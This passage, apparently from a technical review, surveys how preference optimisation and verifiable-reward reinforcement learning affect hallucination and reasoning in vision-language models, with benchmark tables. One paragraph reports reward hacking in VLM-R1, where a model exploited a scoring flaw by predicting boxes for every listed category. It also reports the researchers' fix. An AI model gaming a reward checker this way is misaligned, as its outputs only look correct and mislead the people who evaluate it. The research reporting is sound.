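| CHAIR-DPO (2025) | LLaVA-MORE-8B | 77,000 | 50.5 | – | 9.2 |
| UE-DPO (2026) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5,700 | 55.7 | – | 13.7 |
| UE-DPO (2026) | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5,700 | 43.2 | 30.6 | 16.7 |

CHAIR-DPO has no separate entry for plain DPO because it uses the plain DPO loss and changes only the pairs.

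Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows, because the same LLaVA-1.5-7B model scores from 47.4% to 55.7% before preference training. Its object-level score varies even more, from 15.9% in the mDPO experiments to 25.6% in the CHAIR-DPO experiments. CHAIR-DPO also has an advantage on this benchmark because it picks its preferred answers using the same kind of score that the benchmark reports.

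Fu and colleagues used CHiP to train two models, Muffin (13 billion parameters) and LLaVA-1.6 (7 billion), on about 5,000 pairs. On Object HalBench, hallucination rates were lower with CHiP than with plain DPO, by 52.7% for Muffin and 55.5% for LLaVA. These reductions are relative, so a 52.7% cut would lower the share of descriptions that mention absent objects from 20% to about 9.5%. Compared with the original models, CHiP reduced the response-level hallucination rate by 71.2% for Muffin and 65.3% for LLaVA.

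The gains on MMHal-Bench are smaller. UE-DPO lowered the hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 49% to 41%, or about eight answers, while plain DPO raised it to 52%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO lowered the rate from 57% to 54%, or about three answers, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues also asked experts to compare Bunny's answers after mDPO with its answers after plain DPO. The experts judged the mDPO answer to be as good or better for 89% of questions.

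### Do models hallucinate less because they say less?

Preference optimisation reduces hallucination to some extent. Compagnoni and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with three values of $\beta$, the setting that controls how close a model stays to its starting point, and measured the results on AMBER (all figures in per cent).

| | Descriptions with an absent object | Named objects that are absent | Coverage |
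|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.0 | 7.6 | 51.7 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 18.4 | 3.8 | 48.7 |
| $\beta = 0.3$ | 16.2 | 3.2 | 47.4 |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 14.7 | 3.0 | 46.6 |

At lower values of $\beta$, the model hallucinates less but also mentions fewer real objects. Coverage fell by only about a tenth, however, while the share of descriptions with an absent object fell by more than half. If the model had left out objects at random, the share of named objects that are absent would have stayed near 7.6%. It fell to 3.0%, so the model became more selective. It may recognise objects better, or it may have learned to leave out those it is unsure of; the figures are consistent with both explanations.

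REVERSE, another method in the same comparison, cut the share of descriptions that mention an absent object to 10.2%, but coverage fell to 26.9%, about half the original model's.

Preference optimisation can reduce hallucination without lowering coverage. With mDPO, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 34.7% to 24.5%, and its coverage rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.4%. Bunny's share fell further, from 64.9% to 37.7%, but its coverage also fell, from 75.6% to 67.4%.

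Models can also become too cautious on yes-or-no questions. After UE-DPO, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on AMBER's questions fell from 90.0% to 85.1%, while its F1 score, which Zhang and colleagues use to measure performance on questions whose correct answer is "no", rose from 86.0% to 89.5%. They explain that the model answered "yes" less often and so denied more things that were there. A radiologist would not want a model that invented fewer fractures but missed more. Zhang and colleagues report no coverage figures, so it is unclear whether the model's descriptions also left out more.

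### Newer models and other kinds of error

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, is still often used for testing. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026), for example, uses its 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, with about 5,000 pairs for each. The UE-DPO results on Qwen2.5-VL-3B show that the gains can carry over to a newer, though small, model.

Models trained to write reasoning traces have proved harder to improve. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied two existing methods to five such models and had them describe 300 photographs. One method, RLAIF-V, builds preference pairs by checking separate claims. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it had cut the response-level score of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 55.7% to 16.0%. On the five reasoning models, its effect ranged from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 2.3. The other method, OPA-DPO, fine-tunes a model on corrected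 answers before applying DPO. It lowered the score for three models by up to 2.7 points, left one unchanged and raised one. Fang and colleagues had to adapt both methods to reasoning models, which may partly explain the disappointing results.

Evidence on attributes and relations comes mainly from AMBER's yes-or-no questions. Training with UE-DPO on 16,000 pairs raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on these questions from 71.7% to 81.7%. The questions also ask whether an object is present, so most of the gain could come from objects. Fang and colleagues also used a test in which a GPT-4 model compares each sentence of a description with detailed human annotations, including positions, attributes and relations. Their method, C3PO, reduced the share of hallucinated sentences by 14.05% for Orsta-R1, one of the five models.

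Video models can also get the order of events wrong. *PaMi-VDPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss like mDPO's image term, with an altered clip in place of the damaged image. If an alteration doesn't affect the answer, training penalises a correct answer. Playing a clip backwards, for example, changes the answer to "Did she sit down or stand up?" but not to "What colour is the chair?" Some alterations improved hallucination scores but hurt general video understanding. Using another clip from the same video improved hallucination scores by 3.5 points but lowered general test scores by 1.1.

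Their solution is to make several altered clips and give the most weight to the one that changes the model's output most. With 10,000 examples, this raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score on VideoHallucer, a video hallucination benchmark, by 5.3% and kept its general scores stable.

### Mixed preference optimisation

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, used preference optimisation to improve reasoning as well as reduce hallucination. They were motivated by the finding that InternVL2-8B, an open model, scored lower on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, when it reasoned first (56.8%) than when it answered directly (58.3%). They attribute the drop to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the next token of a correct text. In use, the model must continue from its own text, including any mistakes,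 and more mistakes can build up over a long trace.

Their method, mixed preference optimisation (MPO), compares whole responses, including both the trace and the answer. They built about 2.5 million pairs from questions with a known answer. The model writes several responses to each question, and a program checks the final answers but not the steps. A response with the right answer can become the preferred one in a pair, and a response with a wrong or unclear answer becomes the rejected one. Traces A and B in the three-cups example both end in the correct answer, so both could be preferred.

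Another 750,000 pairs come from questions whose answers a program can't check. The model's ordinary response is the preferred one. To make the rejected response, the method keeps the first half of the preferred one and has the model write a new second half without the image. The new ending can draw only on the question, the first half and the language prior, so it will usually contain more hallucinations. Nobody checks the original response, and any error in its first half appears in both versions.

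This method reduces hallucination about as well as checking claims one by one, and it used 57.5% as many tokens per pair. When the team replaced the rejected answers in the RLAIF-V data with ones made this way, training lowered InternVL2-8B's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 18.4% to 7.6%, compared with 7.3% for the original RLAIF-V pairs.

The MPO loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}} = w_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + w_q\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{quality}} + w_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{generation}}.$$

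The weights $w_p$, $w_q$ and $w_g$ set how much each part counts. The first part is the DPO loss, which compares the two responses. The second judges each response separately. If $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ stand for $\beta$ times the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{quality}} = -\log\sigma(\rho_w-\delta) - \log\sigma(\delta-\rho_l),$$

where $\delta$ is a moving average of earlier rewards. This pushes the preferred response above the average and the rejected one below it. Like the anchor in mDPO, it discourages the model from lowering the probability of both responses at once. The third part is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response, averaged over its tokens:

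$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{generation}} = -\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid v,q).$$

The third part, the supervised term, was essential. Models trained with DPO alone on this much data could produce repetitive text or poor reasoning, and writing a trace gave them little or no advantage over answering directly. Adding the supervised term to DPO and its variants made reasoning helpful again.

After MPO, InternVL2-8B scored 67.0% on MathVista with reasoning and 64.5% without. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone reached 64.2% with reasoning, so the model learned something from the comparisons that it did not learn from imitation. The largest gain, from 59.3% to 79.2%, was on M3CoT, a test of reasoning in several subjects, but the training data also drew on M3CoT. On POPE, which tests whether a model recognises which objects are present, the score with reasoning rose from 82.9 to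 88.1, while the score for direct answers went from 86.9 to 87.0. Reasoning before answering therefore made the model less accurate before training and slightly more accurate afterwards. The average grade on MMHal-Bench rose from 3.3 to 3.5.

MPO then became a regular stage in training InternVL models. *InternVL3* (2025) compares seven model sizes with and without it. Gains in average score across seven reasoning benchmarks ranged from 0.5 points for the smallest model to 4.5 points for the 38-billion-parameter model. Some individual scores fell, and the 2-billion-parameter model dropped from 59.0 to 57.0 on MathVista.

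More recent work combines preference optimisation with online reinforcement learning, which scores new responses as the model changes. In *InternVL3.5* (2025), MPO raises average reasoning scores by up to 3.5%, and a second, online stage raises them further. Together, the two stages outperformed online training alone in half the computing time. *Long Grounded Thoughts* (2025) compares the two approaches after the same supervised training. DPO averaged 0.740 on four benchmarks and GRPO averaged 0.757. Preference optimisation therefore comes close to online training on accuracy, but these scores do not measure whether the reasoning steps are true.

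### Preferences over parts of a trace

Some methods apply preferences to smaller parts of a response. *VisRL* (2025) applies DPO to each of two steps. The model first draws a box around the relevant part of the image, then answers using both the enlarged crop and the full image. A box is easier to check than a sentence, but a model can select the right region and still misread it. *Fine-Grained Preference Optimization Improves Spatial Reasoning in VLMs* (2025) separates the description in a trace from the reasoning and gives each its own preference strength.

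Fang and colleagues' C3PO trains on the trace separately from the answer. It first removes the least informative 10% of tokens from the model's own traces and fine-tunes the model on the shortened traces. Another model, Qwen3-VL, then uses the image, the question and the correct answer to correct hallucinated statements in the original traces. The corrected trace is preferred and the original is rejected. Two further rejected traces come from a partly masked image and from a prompt that tells the model to follow its language prior. One part of the loss compares traces alone, and another compares traces together with their answers.

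C3PO lowered the response-level score of all five reasoning models, by between 1.7 and 5.4 points. Orsta-R1 fell the most, from 40.7% to 35.3%. It ended at 37.3% when Fang and colleagues left out the term that compares traces alone, and at 39.7% when they left out the term that treats the trace and the answer as a whole. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the second term.

Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Matters*, take a different approach, called RC-DPO. They keep the preferred answer $a_w$ fixed and change the trace before it, from a good one, $c_w$, to a damaged one, $c_l$. To the usual DPO loss they add

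$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RC}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_w\mid v,q,c_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w\mid v,q,c_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a_w\mid v,q,c_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w\mid v,q,c_l)}\right).$$

The loss falls when a good trace makes the right answer more likely than a damaged trace does. The good traces come from a search through many reasoning paths. A checking model scores each path on whether it agrees with the image, is logical and reaches a correct answer. The method damages a trace by removing the 20% of its tokens that attend most to the image.

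With 10,000 examples for a warm start and 5,000 for preference training, RC-DPO lowered the response-level hallucination scores of four reasoning models by 7.4 to 15.0 points. R1-Onevision's score fell from 36.7% to 21.7%. These results look much better than C3PO's, but the starting scores differ. MM-Eureka starts at 34.0% here and at 44.0% in the C3PO experiments, where it ends at 40.0%. It therefore hallucinates more after C3PO training than it does before RC-DPO training, even though the two papers share several researchers.

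The added loss also does less for the reasoning steps than its name suggests, because it contains only probabilities of the answer given the trace. It therefore trains the model to use a good trace rather than to write one. Only the ordinary DPO term directly raises the probability of good steps. The added term could make answers depend more on the trace, which is relevant to causal faithfulness. But a trace with a fifth of its tokens missing is easy to recognise, so the model may learn to react to the gaps without comparing the trace with the image.

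### Did the steps themselves improve?

Kong and colleagues come closest to measuring whether preference optimisation reduces hallucination in the reasoning steps. They scored the traces and answers of a model trained with OPA-DPO separately for mentions of absent objects. Hallucination had fallen overall, but it remained more common in the traces than in the answers. They then trained a version on pairs with identical traces and different answers, and its response-level scores were close to those of the version trained on full responses. They conclude that ordinary DPO mostly trains the model on which answers people prefer and too little on the trace.

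This fits how the loss works, but two models with similar scores may have learned different things. Length may also explain part of the gap between traces and answers, since a longer text is more likely to mention an absent object. Kong and colleagues do not repeat the separate scores for RC-DPO in their main results, so those results do not show how much of its gain came from better traces.

Both teams also found that when a trace mentions no objects absent from the image, the answer almost never does either, and that a hallucinated answer is more likely after a hallucinated trace. Fang and colleagues call their analysis causal, but they did not alter any traces, and a cluttered photograph could cause the same error in both the trace and the answer. The trace and the answer also describe the same scene in these tests, so we should expect some agreement however the model reached its answer.

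*Knowing the Answer Isn't Enough* (Wang, He et al., 2025) scored reasoning quality directly. Its method, PSO, first trains the model with GRPO, then has it write eight responses to each question. Each response's score combines the correctness of its answer with the base model's rating of its reasoning, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a DPO pair. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 69.5% on MathVista after GRPO. PSO raised this to 70.8%, or to 69.8% when the reasoning rating was left out.

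Ratings of the reasoning also rose, but they came from the same scoring system that chose the training pairs. The model may have learned to write in a way this system rates highly, whether or not its steps became more accurate. The published breakdown covers logic, errors, correctness, language and redundancy, but has no separate score for whether statements about the image are true.

The step-by-step measure of Uppaal and colleagues would fill this gap. They also used it to find false perception steps, which the model then rewrote without any training. This reduced the share of unfaithful steps while accuracy held steady, so the steps can improve without changing the answer score. The main results for MPO, PSO, C3PO and RC-DPO include neither such a measurement before and after training on reasoning questions nor a test of causal faithfulness.

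## How does training on checkable answers work for images?

In verifiable-reward training, a program checks the model's answers, so the training needs no preference pairs or reward model. Most researchers who do this with images use GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a text-only model on mathematics problems.

### One step of GRPO

A training step begins with an image $v$ and a question $q$. The model samples a group of $G$ rollouts, $y_1,\dots,y_G$, and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$. In the simplest case, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. GRPO then compares each rollout with its group to get its advantage:

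$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. That network is typically about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

If two of five rollouts correctly answer the earlier question about three cups on a desk, the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 0.49$. Each correct rollout has an advantage of $0.6/0.49 = +1.22$, and each wrong one has an advantage of $-0.4/0.49 = -0.82$.

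| Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One on the left, one in the middle, one on the right, so three." | 3 | 1 | +1.22 |
| "Two on the desk, one on the shelf, so three." | 3 | 1 | +1.22 |
| "One on the left, one in the middle, one on the right, so four." | 4 | 0 | −0.82 |
| "Three, but one is a bowl, so two." | 2 | 0 | −0.82 |
| "Four cups in a row, so four." | 4 | 0 | −0.82 |

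Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. No cup is on a shelf, but the words "one on the shelf" get +1.22, the same as the true description in the first row. The third trace describes the cups correctly but miscounts them, so its true statements get −0.82.

*Beyond Where to Look* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) derives this from the training objective. The paper splits a response into a description of the image and the reasoning that follows. The response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of these two parts, and the same reward multiplies both.

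Some of these errors average out over many questions. If a false claim usually leads to wrong answers, it will receive more negative advantages than positive ones, and training will discourage it. Training will not consistently encourage or discourage a false claim that doesn't affect the answer, but it will make a false claim more likely if that claim tends to accompany right answers.

GRPO then gives token $t$ of rollout $i$ the score

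$$J_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}.$$

It averages these scores over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts in the group, and changes the model's parameters to increase the result. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares a token's probability under the current model with its probability under the model that wrote the rollouts:

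$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi(y_{i,t}\mid v,q,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid v,q,y_{i,<t})}.$$

Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. If $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model sampled it, the objective rewards raising that probability only up to 0.12 in a correct rollout, and lowering it only down to 0.08 in a wrong one. Clipping matters only if training makes several updates from the same rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, so the ratio of new to old probability was always 1.

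The last term is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-1,$$

with both probabilities taken for the same token. It is zero when the two models agree. If the model has doubled a token's probability, the term is about 0.19, and with the $\beta$ of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* the penalty is less than 0.01.

### When every rollout gets the same reward

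If all five rollouts answer "three", every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from the rewards, even if one of the five traces describes a cup on a shelf that isn't in the image. The same happens when every answer in a group is wrong.

Questions with zero advantages become more common as training proceeds. When Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL in *VL-Rethinker*, the share of questions with non-zero advantages fell from about 40% to below 20% within 256 updates. They fill the gaps in each batch with stored rollouts from earlier steps, choosing those with large advantages more often. A stored advantage may be out of date because it compares a rollout with others from an earlier version of the model.

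In *MM-Eureka*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2025) discard the uniform groups and draw new questions until the batch is full. When they trained without this filter, accuracy rose at first and later fell almost to zero.

### What a program can check

| Type of answer | What the program compares |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The chosen letter with the correct one |
| Number, count or formula | The value with the known one, allowing for different notation |
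| Category, such as a plant species | The name with the correct label |
| Location of an object | The predicted box with the true box |
| Format | The response with a template, such as separate tags for reasoning and answer |

A model can pass these checks by luck. A random guess among four options earns the reward a quarter of the time, so Meng and colleagues trained only on fill-in-the-blank problems.

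For boxes, the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box of the right size that sits half a width too far to the left has an IoU of one third, so the model still gets partial credit.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-RFT*, average the IoU over all the boxes a model predicts and ignore matches below a threshold. *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (2025) sets its threshold at 0.5. Liu and colleagues also add a reward based on the confidence the model states for each box. A box with confidence $c$ earns $c$ if it matches a real object and $1-c$ if it doesn't. This rule favours extreme values, so a model with a 70% chance of being right earns the most, on average, by stating 100% confidence.

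Format rewards vary more. Meng and colleagues give 1 for a right answer and 0.5 for the right format. *Vision-R1* (Huang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives its final model 1 only if both are right. A separate format reward can produce large advantages even when every answer in a group is correct. If four rollouts earn 1.5 and one earns 1.0 for leaving out a tag, that one gets an advantage of −2, and the model learns about formatting but not about how to answer the question.

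Models can also game a checkable reward. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to find every object on a list, some of which were not in the image. Their first reward was mean average precision, the standard score for object detection. The scoring code skipped categories absent from the image, so the model could predict boxes for everything on the list without losing reward. Its responses grew long and repetitive, and its score on a test with all 80 categories of the COCO dataset fell from 14.2 to 11.8.

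Shen and colleagues then multiplied the reward by the ratio of true to predicted boxes, capped at 1, so that predicting six boxes for three objects halves the reward. With this change the score rose to 21.1.

An open description has no single correct version, so a program cannot check it against a stored answer. In *SFT or RL?*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) score open-ended answers with a reward model and reward only those that score higher than a reference answer. The reward then depends again on a learned model, which may miss hallucinations.

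Programs can't check most intermediate claims either. To check "one on the shelf", a program would need the location of each cup and a way to identify which cup the phrase refers to. Training sets usually store only the final answer, so step rewards mostly rely on judge models.

### From text to images in 2025

DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model from early 2025, showed how much rule-based rewards could improve reasoning. By April, several teams had applied the same method to images.

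Visual-RFT used checkable answers to train the small Qwen2-VL-2B to name types of flower, pet, aircraft and car from about one image per category. Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy from 56.0% to 80.3%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same images lowered it to 51.7%. With 16 images per category, reinforcement learning reached 85.3% and supervised fine-tuning 64.0%. Such large gains from so few images suggest that the model already contained much of the necessary knowledge.

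VLM-R1 tested whether the training carries over to harder questions. The model learned to locate objects from descriptions of their position or appearance. The test also required background knowledge, such as working out which football player was the goalkeeper. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 56.5% to 63.1%, and supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 54.8%.

MM-Eureka applied the method to 15,616 school mathematics problems with images. On a test of mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 53.5% to 64.5%, compared with 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Its physics score rose by 10.8 points, although it had trained only on mathematics.

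Meng and colleagues also found that their 32-billion-parameter model became more reliable on mathematics problems that the original had solved at least once in eight attempts, but the number of problems it never solved hardly changed. They conclude that training makes a model better at using what it knows and adds little new knowledge. This fits how GRPO works, since a question that every rollout gets wrong provides no advantage to learn from. However, eight attempts could miss an ability the model rarely uses.

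In text-only models, this kind of training had led to longer traces in which the model checks and corrects itself. Wang and colleagues did not see this reliably in vision-language models, so in VL-Rethinker they prompt for it during training. They add a short instruction to the end of some rollouts, telling the model to check or question its response. They keep the continuations that end in a right answer and train the model to imitate them. A re-check that misdescribes the image can pass this filter if the answer is right.

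Chen and colleagues saw phrases such as "wait" and "double-check" appear without prompting, but the models that used them more often did not reliably score higher.

### Does a warm start help?

A warm start gives the model example reasoning traces to imitate before reinforcement learning begins. For Vision-R1, Huang and colleagues built 200,000 traces with DeepSeek-R1, which accepts only text. A vision-language model wrote a detailed description of each image, and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned from that description. The team kept the traces with correct final answers and paired them with the original images. A trace could therefore contain errors from the description if its final answer was still correct.

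They then compared several training schedules on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 50.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with length limits | 51.8 |
| Warm start only | 44.5 |
| Warm start, then reinforcement learning | 47.7 |
| Warm start, then reinforcement learning with length limits | 55.4 |

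The warm start on its own made the model worse. The model wrote very long traces, and the correct ones tended to be shorter. Huang and colleagues therefore limited responses to about 4,000 tokens in the first stage of reinforcement learning and 8,000 in the second. The warm start helped only when combined with these limits.

Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about warm starts. They made their traces in a similar way, from captions and DeepSeek-R1, then had another model remove phrases that mentioned the caption so that the traces read as though the writer had looked at the image. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 28.8% before training and 32.5% after GRPO alone. With training on 25,000 warm-start examples before GRPO, it averaged only 19.8%. Even 5,000 examples hurt performance in a test on a smaller model.

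The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions. In both, imitating the traces lowered accuracy, and reinforcement learning without length limits did not recover the lost accuracy. Chen and colleagues did not try length limits and ran only 49 updates of reinforcement learning. A warm start may therefore help when the later training is long enough and keeps the traces short. Neither team measured whether a warm start made the reasoning steps more faithful to the image.

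### How much accuracy does it add?

MathVista, the mathematics benchmark from the MPO results, allows a rough comparison. The first four rows all start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker-7B (Chen and colleagues) | 68.1 | 68.0 |
| MM-Eureka-7B | 68.2 | 73.0 |
| Vision-R1-7B, including its warm start | 68.1 | 73.5 |
| Answer-only baseline in *MIRL* | 69.1 | 77.9 |
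| VL-Rethinker-72B | 74.8 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.5 | 88.3 |

The gains on the same starting model range from zero to almost nine points, with different data and amounts of training. Differences in testing can matter as much. The official score of Qwen2.5-VL-32B is 74.7%, but Meng and colleagues measured 71.7% themselves. MM-Eureka-32B scored 74.8%, a gain of 0.1 points over the official score or 3.1 over the measured one.

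A model's average score can also rise while its score on one type of problem falls. After its first stage of training, MM-Eureka-32B had improved overall, but its score on MathVista's geometry problems had dropped from 74.0% to 56.7%. A second stage with geometry data raised it to 70.2%.

Part of a gain in accuracy may come from learning how to answer a particular type of question. When Chen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice reward from their mix of rule-based rewards, accuracy on WeMath, a benchmark with only multiple-choice questions, fell from 30.1% to 18.4%. Removing the reward for boxes made almost no difference on the mathematics benchmarks.

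The baseline in the fourth row comes from *MIRL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and discards uniform groups, using 16 rollouts per question. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 54.8% to 69.8%. More than a third of that rise came from MathVerse, where accuracy rose from 35.1% to 68.1%. Huang and colleagues report 46.7% on MathVerse for the same untrained model, so it may have lost points in *MIRL*'s evaluation by not following the required format. On RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, accuracy fell from 59.4% to 58.8%.

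Developers of newer open models use reinforcement learning as a regular stage of training. InternVL3.5 has an online stage after preference optimisation, and Alibaba's Qwen team trains Qwen3.5 with verifiable rewards after supervised fine-tuning. *HopChain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of this training, using preliminary versions of the Qwen3.5 training data. It also tests a new kind of question, which links several steps that each require another look at the image and has a single number as its answer. Four annotators solved each question independently, and the researchers kept only the questions on which all four agreed.

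The table shows results for the larger of their two models, Qwen3.5-397B (accuracy in per cent).

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary questions | Linked questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision (mathematics) | 77.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| CharXiv (charts) | 70.0 | 74.6 | 77.2 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 79.9 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| HallusionBench (hallucination and visual illusions) | 65.8 | 67.5 | 67.9 |

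Adding the linked questions improved each model's scores on 20 of 24 benchmarks. The gains on mathematics and charts are clear, but the hallucination score changed by only about two points in total, and not at all for the smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B.

Longer chains seem to work better. On five benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 70.4% when trained with the full questions, 66.7% with only the second half of each chain and 64.3% with only the last step. Training on ordinary questions alone gave 68.5%, so adding the shortened questions lowered the average.

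Wang and colleagues argue that a correct final number usually requires correct intermediate steps, but their own example shows that errors can cancel. The model must add the visible eyes of a toy sheep (two) to those of a doll (none), then use the sum in further calculations that end in 72. A trace that swaps the two counts also ends in 72 and receives the full reward.

They also had annotators classify a sample of the wrong answers that the larger model gave after training on ordinary questions. The most common cause was misperceiving the image. Higher accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model has learned to see better. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy rose even when every training image was replaced with a blank one.

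## Does training on answers teach models to use the image?

A right answer earns the same reward whether the model read it off the image or guessed it from the wording of the question. Accuracy can therefore rise during training even if the model gets no better at using images. Researchers have tested for this by removing or swapping images during training and afterwards.

### Training on the wrong images

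In the blank-image experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on about 2,100 geometry problems. One version trained on the intact problems. The others trained with a blank image in place of each diagram, a randomly chosen diagram, or the correct diagram without the question's text. The table shows each version's average accuracy (in per cent) on four mathematics benchmarks, where every version received the correct images and the full text.

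| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.72 | 50.89 |
| Correct images and text | 44.74 | 53.52 |
| Blank images | 42.25 | 53.15 |
| Random images | 42.45 | 54.23 |
| Text stripped out | 42.34 | 53.51 |

The 7B model gained almost as much from training with blank images as with correct ones. Random images scored 0.7 points higher than correct ones, but that gap is too small to show that wrong diagrams are better. The 3B model gained 5.0 points with correct images and about half as much with damaged data, so the images contributed to its training.

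A model that can't see the diagram can still earn rewards. Suppose a problem reads, "The triangle is isosceles and its top angle is 40°. Find x", and the diagram marks a base angle as x. Given a blank image, the model may assume that x is a base angle and calculate (180 − 40)/2 = 70. Because the answer is right, GRPO reinforces the made-up position of x along with the sound algebra.

Such successes are rare (before training, the 7B model solved 9.7% of the geometry problems with blank images), but GRPO amplifies them. If one rollout in a group of five is right, it gets an advantage of +2 and each of the four wrong ones gets −0.5. Zhang and colleagues argue that some of the lucky rollouts contain good textual reasoning, which training strengthens, while most of the invented details lead to wrong answers and become less likely.

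Their other results support this explanation. By the end of training, the 7B model solved 14.1% of the problems with blank images, but the versions trained on damaged inputs had no clear advantage over the normally trained one when all were tested on damaged inputs. Those versions had apparently learned to reason better in general, rather than to guess what a missing diagram shows.

Normal training left the 7B model about as dependent on images as before, at least on these benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues blanked the images at test time, the trained model fell from 53.52% to 30.68%, a loss of about 23 points, while the untrained model lost about 22.

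The gains were also uneven. MathVerse presents the same kind of problem with varying amounts of text. Normal training raised the 7B model's accuracy by 5.0 points on the versions with the most text, but by only 0.8 to 1.9 points on the others.

Most of the training data was geometry, where much of the difficulty is in the calculation. Zhang and colleagues repeated the blank-image test with 7,000 mixed mathematics problems and with CLEVR, a dataset of questions about simple rendered objects. The 7B model trained on blank images again scored within 0.6 points of the one trained normally. But the models were still tested on mathematics benchmarks, and a model trained on CLEVR without seeing the objects might do much worse at counting them.

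### Does training help less when the problem is perception?

If answer rewards mainly improve reasoning, they should help less on benchmarks where models fail because they misread the image. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, tested this by giving models two kinds of help with questions they had got wrong:

- A stronger model described the image without seeing the question, and the original model tried again with this description. Errors that disappeared counted as perceptual.
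- The original model described the image, and the stronger model answered from that description. Errors that disappeared counted as errors of reasoning.

An error could count as fixable both by better descriptions and by better reasoning. Across 17 benchmarks, reinforcement learning brought smaller gains where better descriptions would have fixed more errors, and larger gains where better reasoning would have fixed a larger share of the fixable errors. A benchmark's reputation was a poor guide to which of the two a model needed. On MathVista, which is supposed to test mathematical reasoning, better descriptions fixed more errors than better reasoning did for all four models.

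That last comparison somewhat favours perception. Yang and colleagues used two stronger models and tried each description both with and without the original image, so the weaker model had up to four chances to correct an error in the perception test but two in the reasoning test. More chances allow more lucky guesses. This affects the comparison between the two kinds of error more than it affects the trend across benchmarks, which is the more important result.

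Two other studies fit the trend. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) measured vision and reasoning separately and found that neither improved steadily from the base model to the one trained with reinforcement learning. The training mainly improved reasoning and how models connect their reasoning to the image. In *BabyVision* (2026), training Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with verifiable rewards helped least with visual tracking, which is hard to do in words.

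### Medical questions with swapped images

A model that answers from the question alone would be especially dangerous in medicine. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: one without medical training, one trained with verifiable rewards on medical text, and one trained the same way on medical images and text. They drew 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and paired each question in turn with the correct image, a plain grey image, and a random image from the same benchmark.

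| | No medical training | Text only | Images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the correct image (%) | 56.5 | 56.2 | 58.8 |
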